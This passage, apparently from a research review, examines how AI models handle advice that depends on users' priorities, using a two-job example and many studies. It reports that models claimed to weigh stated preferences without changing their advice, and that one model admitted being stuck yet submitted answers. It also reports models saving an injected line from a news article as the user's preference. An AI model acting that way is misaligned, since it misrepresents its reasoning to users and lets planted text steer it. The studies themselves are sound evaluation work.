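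If the tax on the extra salary could be anywhere from $2,000 to $5,000, the job threshold also has a range, from about $14 to $23 an hour. An assistant could then recommend job A to users who value an hour at less than $14 and job B to those who value it at more than $23. Users in between should check the tax before deciding.

Some missing facts matter more than the tax. If job A let the user work from home two days a week, the user would drive for 264 hours a year, compared with 110 for job B. The difference would shrink from 330 hours to 154, and the threshold would rise to at least $43. An assistant that asks about working from home might therefore change more users' decisions than one that asks about the tax.

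A threshold can also cover several priorities without a separate branch for every combination. Suppose the work at job A is more interesting, and the user would give up *s* dollars a year for that. Job A is then better if 6,600 + *s* is more than 330*v*. A user who values an hour at $30 loses $9,900 worth of time by taking job A, so job A is better for them only if the more interesting work is worth more than $3,300 a year.

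Users may not know what an hour is worth to them. With two options, the threshold partly restates the choice, since taking job A means accepting $20 an hour. The threshold can still help someone who has another figure to compare it with, such as the lowest rate they would accept for overtime. But that figure may mislead them, because giving up one Saturday morning for overtime is different from losing part of every evening.

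People's thresholds also vary. *GRADE: going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of how much bleeding risk patients would accept from warfarin in return for fewer strokes. A few would accept only a small risk. The article concludes that a strong recommendation for warfarin makes sense only for patients at high risk of stroke, who benefit enough that nearly all of them would accept the bleeding risk. Similarly, if job A left the user only $500 better off, the threshold would be about $1.50 an hour, and nearly everyone would value their time at more than that.

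These rules come more from experience and argument than from experiments. Andrews and colleagues did run a randomized trial of three ways to word strong and weak recommendations, such as "clinicians should" and "clinicians might", and none was clearly better at conveying the difference. The trial didn't test whether a stated condition helps people choose the option that suits them.

### Whether models' advice follows the patient's values

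A conditional recommendation is useful only if the advice for each condition fits that condition. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much language models change their medical advice when a patient states a preference.

Basu turned notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, into short case descriptions. The main experiment used two of these. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor, while the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case came in 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 that each added a different sentence from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The 12 sentences covered both sides of six issues: risk, cost, quality or length of life, natural or conventional treatment, the burden of treatment,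 and how much the patient wanted to decide for themselves.

Four models answered every version once, for 104 trials. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its own advice was, from 1 to 5. Basu measured how far this score moved from the version without a preference and divided the difference by four, the largest possible shift. For eight of the 12 preferences, Basu had also decided in advance which way the score should move. For example, a patient who wants the safest option should get less aggressive advice.

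| | Score with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the possible range | Preferences that moved the score as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

Every model reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, but the average shift in scores was only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range, or about half a point to one point. Basu also describes this shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't match these figures. In six of the seven cases where the score didn't move as expected, it didn't change at all. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a patient's preference for quality of life over length of life had influenced its advice, but it gave the same scores as for a patient who expressed no preference.

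This could easily mislead users. A reply that begins "Since you want to avoid side effects" sounds as if the assistant has fitted its advice to the user, even if everyone would have received the same advice. The models' perfect record of acknowledging preferences is less surprising given that they were instructed to take stated preferences into account and to mark whether they had acknowledged them.

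The small shifts are harder to interpret, partly because the averages include four preferences, about treatment burden and who decides, that Basu didn't expect to change how aggressive the advice was. Leaving them out raises the range to about 0.17 to 0.30. A model's starting score also limits how far it can shift. A model that starts at 3 can move by at most two points, or 0.5 on Basu's index, and one that starts at 2 can become only one point less aggressive.

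It also isn't clear how much the advice should have changed. A patient having chemotherapy probably needs a regular doctor whatever they think about natural remedies, and a strong recommendation should stay the same for nearly everyone. Basu chose cases by searching the notes for words such as "options" and "side effect", and nobody checked independently that the decisions in them were preference-sensitive. No doctor scored the advice either, so a model could have changed the treatment it recommended without changing its score, or changed its score without changing the treatment.

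Basu's tests in February 2026 covered only two cases, with one answer to each version, so the results are weak evidence about medical advice in general. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. The method is more useful than the results, because a developer could give a current assistant the job request with and without "I would give up a lot of money to be home by six" and see whether the recommendation changes.

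### Default leanings and value labels

The first column of the table shows how each model leaned when the patient stated no preference. GPT-5.2 gave the most aggressive advice, averaging 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. The same patient could therefore get more or less aggressive advice depending on which assistant they used, much as women in Rapid City got the treatment their surgeon preferred without knowing it.

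The RAISE Symposium, a meeting on the ethics of AI in healthcare, proposed disclosing such leanings through "Values In the Model" labels, similar to the nutrition labels on food. The labels would cover values that affect an individual's care, such as tolerance for risk, and values about how to distribute resources. Basu's experiment was an attempt to supply figures for these labels.

Basu concludes that labels need separate figures for each area of medicine, because GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case. Such a label would still describe only the model's usual leaning, whereas a stated value assumption shows the user the assumption behind a particular answer. For someone choosing between two jobs, "I'm assuming the money matters more to you" is more useful than a label that rates the assistant 3.5 out of 5 for favoring income.

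Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case.

| Instruction | Average shift | Preferences that moved the score as expected |
|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 0.17 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values and explain how each affected the advice | 0.15 | 4 of 8 |
| Score every treatment against several criteria | 0.23 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what the advice would be for the opposite values | 0.23 | 4 of 8 |
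| Follow examples of how values should change advice | 0.23 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second pass check the advice | 0.17 | 4 of 8 |
| Report the model's own default leanings first | 0.23 | 5 of 8 |

Two of these resemble strategies an assistant could use. Explaining the advice for the opposite values is close to a conditional recommendation, and reporting default leanings is close to stating a value assumption. Neither these two nor any of the others made a statistically significant difference. The best results amount to one more preference out of eight, in a single case.

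Some of the remedies also had little chance to work. The second pass produced comments, but the model never used them to revise its advice. The instruction about opposite values told the model to give the explanation after it had already made its recommendation. An assistant might do better if it worked out its advice for each priority before writing its reply, but Basu didn't test that order.

Listing the patient's values first didn't help either. The average shift was slightly smaller when they were listed than when they weren't. An assistant that repeats "you want to be home in the evenings" before recommending a job may not have given that wish any weight.

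### Stated assumptions in research reports

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests stated assumptions more directly, though mostly assumptions about facts, in AI agents that search the web and write long reports. The study drew on two weeks of requests from three junior researchers to find out what people leave out of their questions. Of 203 questions that they had to rewrite, 176 originally lacked something that the final version included. The gaps were mostly in scope (such as a place or period), technical terms, and preferences about the answer.

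The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from complete questions in three existing test sets. Three agents answered both versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers by how well they met the needs expressed in the complete question. When all three kinds of detail were missing, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set, but citation accuracy showed no clear decline. Many of these reports were well supported but did not answer the question the user had in mind, like a recommendation to take job A for a user who hates driving.

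The agents asked what the user meant in 0% to 18% of cases, depending on the agent, the test set and the missing detail. They stated an assumption and continued in 3% to 53% of cases, and in most of the rest they showed no sign of noticing that a detail was missing.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four conditions (missing scope, terms, preferences or everything), answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed anything was missing.

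This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because the agents chose when to state one and probably did so when the gap was harder to fill. One question asked how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap tiny worms. When the researchers changed the name to "a fungus", the agent DR Tulu explained how it had interpreted the question and discussed other fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Another question asked how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" left DR Tulu's score at a perfect 1.0.

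An agent is more likely to notice that a question omits the fungus than that it omits the severity, and no agent could guess which fungus the user meant. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* similarly suggests that the gaps agents didn't notice may have been mild enough to fill with a reasonable guess. A fairer test would give an agent the same incomplete question twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions and once without.

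The scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. Each agent gave only one answer, so nobody could respond to "I'm assuming you mean *Arthrobotrys*" with the right name. In the arithmetic for the two jobs, this is the case where *f*, the share of time-minded users who reject the recommendation, is zero and stating the assumption adds nothing.

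Removing preferences lowered performance less than removing scope or technical terms, and the drop was often not statistically significant. However, these preferences were requests about the answer itself, such as its format, depth, intended readers or criteria for comparison, and had little to do with a user's priorities in life. One removed preference, from a question about note-taking software, was "Please provide a detailed comparison of the strengths and weaknesses of these plugins." An agent can still cover most of the right material without that sentence, whereas removing "I would give up a lot of money to be home by six" from the job request could reverse the right answer.

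The drop in scores wasn't always small, even for this kind of preference. In one test set, the agents' average scores were 0.08 to 0.11 lower without preferences, although only 27 of its questions contained any to remove.

### Reasons that match the user's values

When an assistant states a value assumption, users can judge both the recommendation and the reason for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated the two in an experiment with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas and compared replies from three AI advisers.

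In one dilemma, the user could go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but to improve the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. For each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

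Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite option, 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. Random choice would have given each 33%, so the preference was real but modest.

The researchers suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative that still respects what they care about. A simpler possibility is that the third adviser recommended what some participants already preferred and gave them a kind reason for it. The researchers inferred the "right" decision for each participant from the questionnaire and didn't check what the participant would actually have done. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still have wanted to stay home and prepare.

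The preference also depended on what the adviser would do. Participants later chose an adviser, or none, for new tasks without seeing the advice first. The third adviser lost its lead over the first, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser and 38% of the time when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, and the new tasks differed from the earlier dilemmas in several ways, so the change can't be attributed to the adviser's greater control alone.

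Users seem to care whether the reasons behind a recommendation are their own, and an assistant that states its value assumptions lets them check. But the experiment also suggests that appealing to someone's values can make advice attractive even when those values would normally favor a different option. Basu's models reliably mentioned the patient's values but were much less consistent in changing their advice to fit them. A user who checks only whether the reason sounds right could accept a recommendation that doesn't follow from it.

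### Telling people about an AI's values

Knowing that an AI has values of its own might make people more careful with its suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the United States. Each person wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favorite food, while GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Before writing, three of the four groups saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions about topics such as family, trust and religion. In one of those groups, the chart also showed the participant's own answers.

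The AI supplied 36% of the average text in the group that saw no chart, and 24% in the group that saw the AI's values before answering any questions about their own. The average fell from 51% to 36% among Indian participants and from 22% to 11% among Americans. Texts by participants who saw the AI's values first also resembled one another less and contained more personal stories. The AI's share did not fall by a statistically significant amount in the other two groups, including the one that could compare the AI's values with their own.

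The result is less secure than it looks. The group with the clear fall saw a chart and answered the questions about their own values after writing, while the comparison group saw no chart and answered them before writing, so the chart alone may not explain the difference. Another group answered the questions first and then saw the same chart, which makes it a cleaner comparison, and its fall wasn't significant. The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

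The experiment also doesn't show that people used the chart to spot bias in particular suggestions. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart. The chart may have worked as a general warning that the AI wasn't impartial. People whose answers differed more from the AI's used less of its text, but this is only a correlation.

A chart shown once before a task is closer to a "Values In the Model" label than to a stated value assumption, and completing sentences is very different from giving advice. None of these experiments directly tests what happens when an AI states the value assumption behind a recommendation. Stating the assumption might prompt users to check the answer, or it might reassure them, as the clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

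To test the effect of stating a value assumption, researchers could record what participants want from a job, then recommend the same one of two jobs to everyone, telling only half of them what the recommendation assumes they value. They would need to count how many participants switch to the other job when the recommendation doesn't suit them, and how many switch by mistake when it does. Including a tax error in some of the replies would show whether people who agree with the assumption still check the figures.

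## Tests of whether models recognise that an answer depends on the user

Asking about priorities doesn't help a user who only wants a phone number. To use the four strategies only where they help, an assistant needs three separate abilities: noticing that a request lacks something, telling whether the missing piece is a priority or a fact, and acting on this instead of answering as if nothing were missing.

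An assistant can have some of these abilities without the others. It might notice that the job request is incomplete, ask which state the user pays tax in, and then recommend job A without considering the drive. It noticed a missing fact and asked for it, but the user's priorities are still unknown.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that when a question has two meanings, both are present in its wording. When a user leaves out information about their situation, the wording gives no sign of it, and a model can assume a likely value and answer confidently. Missing priorities are usually hard to notice for the same reason. For example, "Which of these two jobs should I take?" is a clear question even though it leaves out what the user wants from a job.

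### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They used 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate test, the same models simply responded to the questions, and another model recorded whether they asked for clarification. The table shows six of the ten models.

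| | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

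Eight of the ten models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it, and like Herlihy and colleagues, they attribute this to training.

There is strong evidence that models don't show that an answer depends on the user, but weaker evidence that they recognise it. Qwen2.5-14B judged 70% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two groups best, but flagged ambiguous questions only about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) left this collection out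 of its main dataset because the collection's annotators had disagreed about how unclear a question must be to count as ambiguous.

The results also provide little evidence about how models handle preference-sensitive requests, because Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguities into six types, such as an unspecified year or two people with the same name, that all concern facts. The models are old too. The newest, GPT-4.1, came out in 2025.

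### Current models and missing preferences

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested newer models on problems closer to a mixed request. In one type, a group is choosing an apartment, and the model doesn't know one comparison in the group's preferences. Under the value-of-information rule, the model should ask only if the missing comparison affects which apartment is best, and otherwise choose an apartment.

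Other problems leave open what the group is trying to achieve. Still others set requirements that no option can meet, and the model should then propose the smallest permitted change. The model has to say which kind of obstacle it faces, so the test covers part of the ability to tell gaps apart, but the obstacle is never a missing fact.

The problems came in pairs, with one calling for action and the other for a question or a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93% of 4,320 problems and Claude 5 Sonnet on 87%. Both models made most of their errors on problems that called for action. Astra got 14% of these wrong and under 1% of the others, while Claude got 22% of these wrong and 4% of the others.

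These models mostly erred by intervening when they didn't need to, whereas Su and Cardie's models almost never asked anything when answering questions. The newer models may be more cautious, but the instructions probably matter too. Li and colleagues listed asking as one of the allowed responses, which a user typing an ordinary request doesn't do. On a subset of 540 pairs, Astra got both decisions right for 77% of pairs, and for 98% when the prompt spelled out exactly what each response had to contain. Error rates on this kind of test therefore depend partly on the prompt.

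When nothing in the request hints that information is missing, models are more likely to fill the gap without comment. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave people's rankings of items to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. Often the ranking didn't settle the question. For example, if a user ranks pay above free time and free time above interesting work, and job A pays better while job B is better on the other two, the ranking doesn't show whether free time and interesting work together outweigh the pay.

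In comparisons like this, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom mentioned making any assumptions. An assistant that asks users to rank their priorities could make the same mistake by treating the ranking as enough to settle the choice.

Hosseini and colleagues also offered models "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer. This helped models notice unsettled questions in some tasks, but in one of them it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the person's preferences did settle the question.

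### Telling a missing priority from a missing fact

Researchers have more often labelled requests by what they lack than tested whether models can do the same labelling. Huang and colleagues divide underspecified questions into four types. Three concern the question's meaning, as in "what's the capital?" with no country named. The fourth is an "undetermined standard or preference", as in a request to recommend the best smartwatches of 2023.

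Their best classifier, the small model Qwen3-4B, correctly labelled 71% of 855 questions and 77% of another 150 that an author trained in linguistics had checked. But the only labels were "underspecified" and "fully specified", so the scores measure whether a model notices that something is missing, not whether it can tell what. A model could score 100% and still treat the smartwatch request as if it lacked a fact.

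*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) uses a language model to label questions as subjective if they invite a value judgment without giving criteria for it. The programming question "Should I learn Rust or Go?" counts as subjective, and a question about a phone's battery capacity doesn't. The labelling instructions list "best" and "should" as typical signs, but these words don't reliably indicate whether an answer depends on the user. "Should I mix bleach and ammonia?" has the same answer for nearly everyone. A request for help with a resignation letter contains neither word, but the user may still be deciding whether to leave.

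The broadest test that includes subjective questions is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It combines 20 datasets and measures how often models decline to give a definite answer when they should. Across the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), models did worst on subjective and underspecified questions.

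Abstention is a poor measure of how well an assistant handles a mixed request, because a reply that lays out both jobs with their tradeoffs and one that says "I can't decide that for you" both count as abstaining, though only the first helps the user. A more useful test would start with a complete version of the job request and remove either a fact, such as the two days a week at home, or a priority, such as the wish to be home by six. The model would then have to name what was missing and say whether the user or a reference source could supply it.

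### Asking questions and leaving decisions to the user

Many tests measure only what models do. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 models on six behaviors meant to keep users in control of their lives, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 requests based on everyday situations, such as choosing between two job offers. The researchers then picked 500 varied requests from the 2,000 rated highest. OpenAI's o3 model graded each reply by starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list. The final score is the average grade, expressed as a percentage.

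The requests that tested whether models ask clarifying questions all lacked crucial information. The average score was 12.8%, and 12 of the 20 models scored below 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with 67%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that asks questions in a test will also ask them in a product with its own instructions.

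In the requests about important decisions, the user asked the model to decide, promised to act on the answer, and gave a reason for not wanting to choose, such as stress. The average score was 38.7%. Anthropic's models averaged 61% and OpenAI's 21%, with OpenAI's ranging from 49% for o3 to 2% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended something. GPT-4.1 received about a third of the points for asking questions but only 3.5% of those for leaving decisions to the user.

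A low score for decisions isn't necessarily bad for users. The test penalises a model for giving a recommendation the user asked for, and Kassirer and colleagues' participants preferred advisers who gave one. A hesitant reply might also include the assumed values. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some experienced users would rather have a best guess than a question.

The grading seems reasonable. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and 0.72 for important decisions. The larger problem, which Li and colleagues' pairs avoid, is that every request in these two groups required the model to ask or hold back. A model that always did so could get full marks, even if it would also refuse to choose between the jobs when job A paid only $500 more.

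What an assistant remembers about a user can also change how it answers. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 choices and found that a stored preference for short answers made them pick an option without giving the tradeoff. Someone who once asked for shorter recipes might therefore be told months later to take job A, with no mention of what they would give up. Models can also store preferences the user never expressed. When Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarized a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, they saved the line as the user's own preference every time.

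### Counting wasted questions

A fair test of asking should penalize needless questions as well as missed gaps. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built one from 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators hid three to five necessary details in each task, and the model could put questions to a simulated colleague, who gave a useful reply only if the question was about one of those details. The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

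> Precision = useful questions ÷ all questions asked
>
> Recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task
>
> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of its 50 questions were useful, so its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44%. If the model had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

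Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Ask-F1 on database tasks, 62%. Given three attempts, it completed 91% of these tasks when it had all the details from the start, but only 38% when it had to ask for them. On programming tasks, no model had an Ask-F1 above 42%, and none completed more than 12% of the tasks when it had to ask.

GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did notice. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Telling a model to look harder for gaps would do little to prevent that kind of failure.

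Training can help models ask better questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by giving it 0.3 points for each useful question, deducting 0.1 for each wasted one, and adding a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Its Ask-F1 and completion rate both rose. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

It's unclear whether this would carry over to questions about priorities, because every hidden detail had to have a single correct answer that the colleague could supply. Users often have no such answer about their own priorities. Ask-F1 would also need adjusting for mixed requests, because it treats a two-option question and an essay question as equally burdensome and gives no credit for stating an assumption that the user can correct.

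### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

Another approach is to see whether different models give different answers. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, send each request to five models and group the answers by meaning. If the models understood a complete request in the same way, their answers should fall into one group. The measure of disagreement is entropy:

> Entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

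Here each *p* is the share of answers in one group. The entropy is 0 when all five answers match, about 0.50 when four agree and one differs, and 0.67 when they split three to two. CLAIM's threshold is 0.45, so one model giving a different answer is enough to mark the request as needing clarification.

CLAIM then drafts three questions, simulates a reply to each, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that most reduces disagreement among their answers. Yang and colleagues used this process to create about 10,000 training examples for one small model, which decides by itself whether to ask a question.

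The trained model made the right decision on 82%, 87% and 65% of requests in three test sets. In the second set, 88% of requests needed clarification, so a model that always asked for it would have done slightly better than the trained model.

CLAIM would misjudge the job request if all five models leaned toward higher pay, because they would all recommend job A, the entropy would be 0, and the request would look complete. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models do share leanings. The study used 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose one option in every dilemma.

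Chen and colleagues grouped the values into four families and counted how often each family won when it conflicted with another. In all three models, benevolence and connection won least often, and exploration and growth beat security and stability overall. The most common conflict on the career forum was between stability and growth, so a leaning shared by the models could affect requests like the one in the job example.

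If five models each independently picked the growth option in 80% of such dilemmas, all five would agree about 33% of the time, and CLAIM's disagreement measure would miss those cases. It would miss about 59% if each model picked growth 90% of the time, and about 6% if each were equally likely to pick either option. Real models have similar training, so they may agree more often than independent ones would.

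This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it. Models with the same average leaning can still disagree about many individual dilemmas, and Chen and colleagues didn't use CLAIM's five models. Running those five on the Reddit dilemmas and counting the unanimous answers would settle it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree on a request that lacks essential information, so CLAIM also has a separate model read the request and judge whether anything is missing. When this judgment conflicts with the entropy, another model decides. This happened on 52% of the training examples, so much of CLAIM's performance on preference-sensitive requests would depend on that model's decisions.

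Agreement between models, or between one model's repeated answers, is weak evidence that a question has an objective answer. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that models have strong, reproducible preferences among baby names, numbers and fictional cities, although no choice is correct. CLAIM's results can also be misleading when models answer carefully. If all five models replied to the job request with the same balanced list of tradeoffs, the entropy would again be 0, even though every model had handled the request well.

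Varying the user instead of the model might better detect when a request leaves out the user's priorities. A developer could have one model advise someone who cares most about pay, then someone who cares most about evenings at home, and mark the request as preference-sensitive if the advice changes. This would catch the job request even if every model favored pay. It would work only if the model's advice responds to stated priorities, and the models Basu tested often changed their advice very little.

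### False alarms when preference-sensitive requests are rare

Whether a detector is good enough depends on how common preference-sensitive requests are. Suppose they make up 6% of requests, a share taken from the usage records covered in the next section. Then out of 1,000 requests, 60 are preference-sensitive and 940 are not. The table compares two invented detectors.

| | Noisy detector | Accurate detector |
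|---|---|---|
| Preference-sensitive requests caught | 42 of 60 (70%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Other requests wrongly flagged | 470 of 940 (50%) | 47 of 940 (5%) |
| Total alarms | 512 | 101 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 53% |

The noisy detector flags most of the requests it should, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Its error rates are realistic, since GPT-4.1 flagged 76% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 52% of the clear ones. A detector with Astra's error rates on Li and colleagues' problems would be right in about 31% of its flags, though real requests are much messier than those problems.

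Reducing the noisy detector's false alarms helps far more than catching the cases it misses. If it caught all 60 preference-sensitive requests but still flagged half of the others, only 11% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 70% but wrongly flagged only 5% of the others, 47% of its alarms would be correct.

Most test sets make this problem hard to see because so many of their requests need clarification. The share ranged from 50% to 88% in the three sets that Yang and colleagues used. If half of all requests were preference-sensitive, even the noisy detector would be right 58% of the time.

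A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if the strategy it triggers is only a small burden on users. In the earlier two-job calculation, asking a question raised the expected score by 0.88 when users' answers were 80% reliable, and the burden of answering subtracted 0.5. Stating the value assumption raised the score by 0.9 if half of the time-minded users switched to job B and nobody switched by mistake. Suppose the burden of reading that sentence subtracts 0.02, and every preference-sensitive request offers the same gains as the job request. The table shows the total gain or loss over 1,000 requests.

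| Requests that trigger the strategy | Clarifying question | Stated value assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Those the noisy detector flags | −219 | +28 |
| Those the accurate detector flags | −3 | +47 |
| All requests | −447 | +34 |

With the noisy detector, asking a question is worthwhile only if the burden on the user is less than about 0.07 points. With the accurate detector, the limit is about 0.47. Clicking one of two options might be that small a burden, but typing an explanation probably wouldn't be. Stating the assumption does well in every row. Stating it on every request even works better than stating it only on those the noisy detector flags, because the detector misses 18 cases and saves only a little reading.

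A conditional recommendation would probably take users more effort than a one-sentence answer but less than a clarifying question, since it takes longer to read but needs no reply. If a model wrongly decides that the answer depends on the user and replaces a correct recommendation with a list of options, users will have more to read and some will choose the wrong option.

The figures for the stated assumption are optimistic if people stop reading a sentence that is usually irrelevant to them. If the assistant adds it to every reply, there is no gain once fewer than about 19% of time-minded users respond to it. With the accurate detector, adding it would still be worthwhile if only 3% responded.

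## What people ask deployed assistants, and what developers tell them to do

The 6% in the false-alarm calculation comes from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A language model then identified 37,657 conversations, just under 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

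Three quarters of these were about health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) or personal finance (11%). About 9,800 conversations, or one in 65 of all those examined, were about careers, though many won't have involved a choice between two jobs.

### Personal guidance and mixed requests

The classifier selected questions such as "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?" It excluded questions seeking objective information or opinions in general terms, so the 6% doesn't measure how common mixed requests are.

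Looking only at personal guidance probably misses many mixed requests. "What are the best smartwatches?" is a general request for an opinion, but the best watch depends on the buyer. A manager choosing between two suppliers also has a mixed request, but it isn't about their personal life. But some personal guidance depends very little on values. The conversations included questions about medication doses and infant care, where the assistant may need to know the baby's weight but rarely the parent's priorities.

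Anthropic's *Values in the wild* used a much broader filter. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values. That left 308,210, or about 44%. Many requests of this kind don't mention a decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, a worker wants advice about a conflict with their boss, and the assistant's answer can favor either assertiveness or harmony.

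Neither figure gives the share of requests that are preference-sensitive, which affects whether asking a question is worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, asking whenever the accurate detector flagged a request lost 3 points per 1,000 requests. If 44% of requests were preference-sensitive instead of 6%, the same policy would gain about 136 points. That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes every such request gains as much from a question as the job request does, and a request for an apology email probably gains less.

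### The values in ordinary advice

*Values in the wild* mainly studied which values Claude expresses. Software removed private details from the conversations, and a version of Claude identified the values in each one and grouped them. Practical values were the most common, followed by values to do with knowledge, social life, protection and personal growth. The most frequent individual values were professionalism, clarity and transparency, which describe how an assistant should work more than what a user should want.

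The results for particular topics are more relevant to mixed requests. When users wanted advice about romantic relationships, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" more often than it usually does. Many people would welcome that, but someone who mainly wants to keep the peace until a wedding is over may get advice that puts boundaries first and not be told that it does.

Anthropic also classified how Claude responded to values that users expressed. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% by acknowledging them and adding another perspective, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. The other 62% fell into four other categories.

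Reframing was most common when people wanted psychological or interpersonal advice. Resistance occurred in cases such as requests for unethical content, so someone asking for help choosing between two jobs is unlikely to encounter it.

Claude was also more likely to mention a value, such as authenticity, if the user had mentioned it. Anthropic couldn't tell from the results when this was appropriate and when it was flattery. Repeating a value doesn't mean the advice reflects it, as Basu's experiment showed.

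Anthropic acknowledges that a model classifying its own conversations may also be biased toward finding the values its developer hoped for. And the main figures don't distinguish replies that state their value assumptions from replies that leave the user to infer them.

### One-sided accounts and pushback

In the 2026 study, Anthropic also measured sycophancy, which is when an assistant agrees with or praises the user too much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

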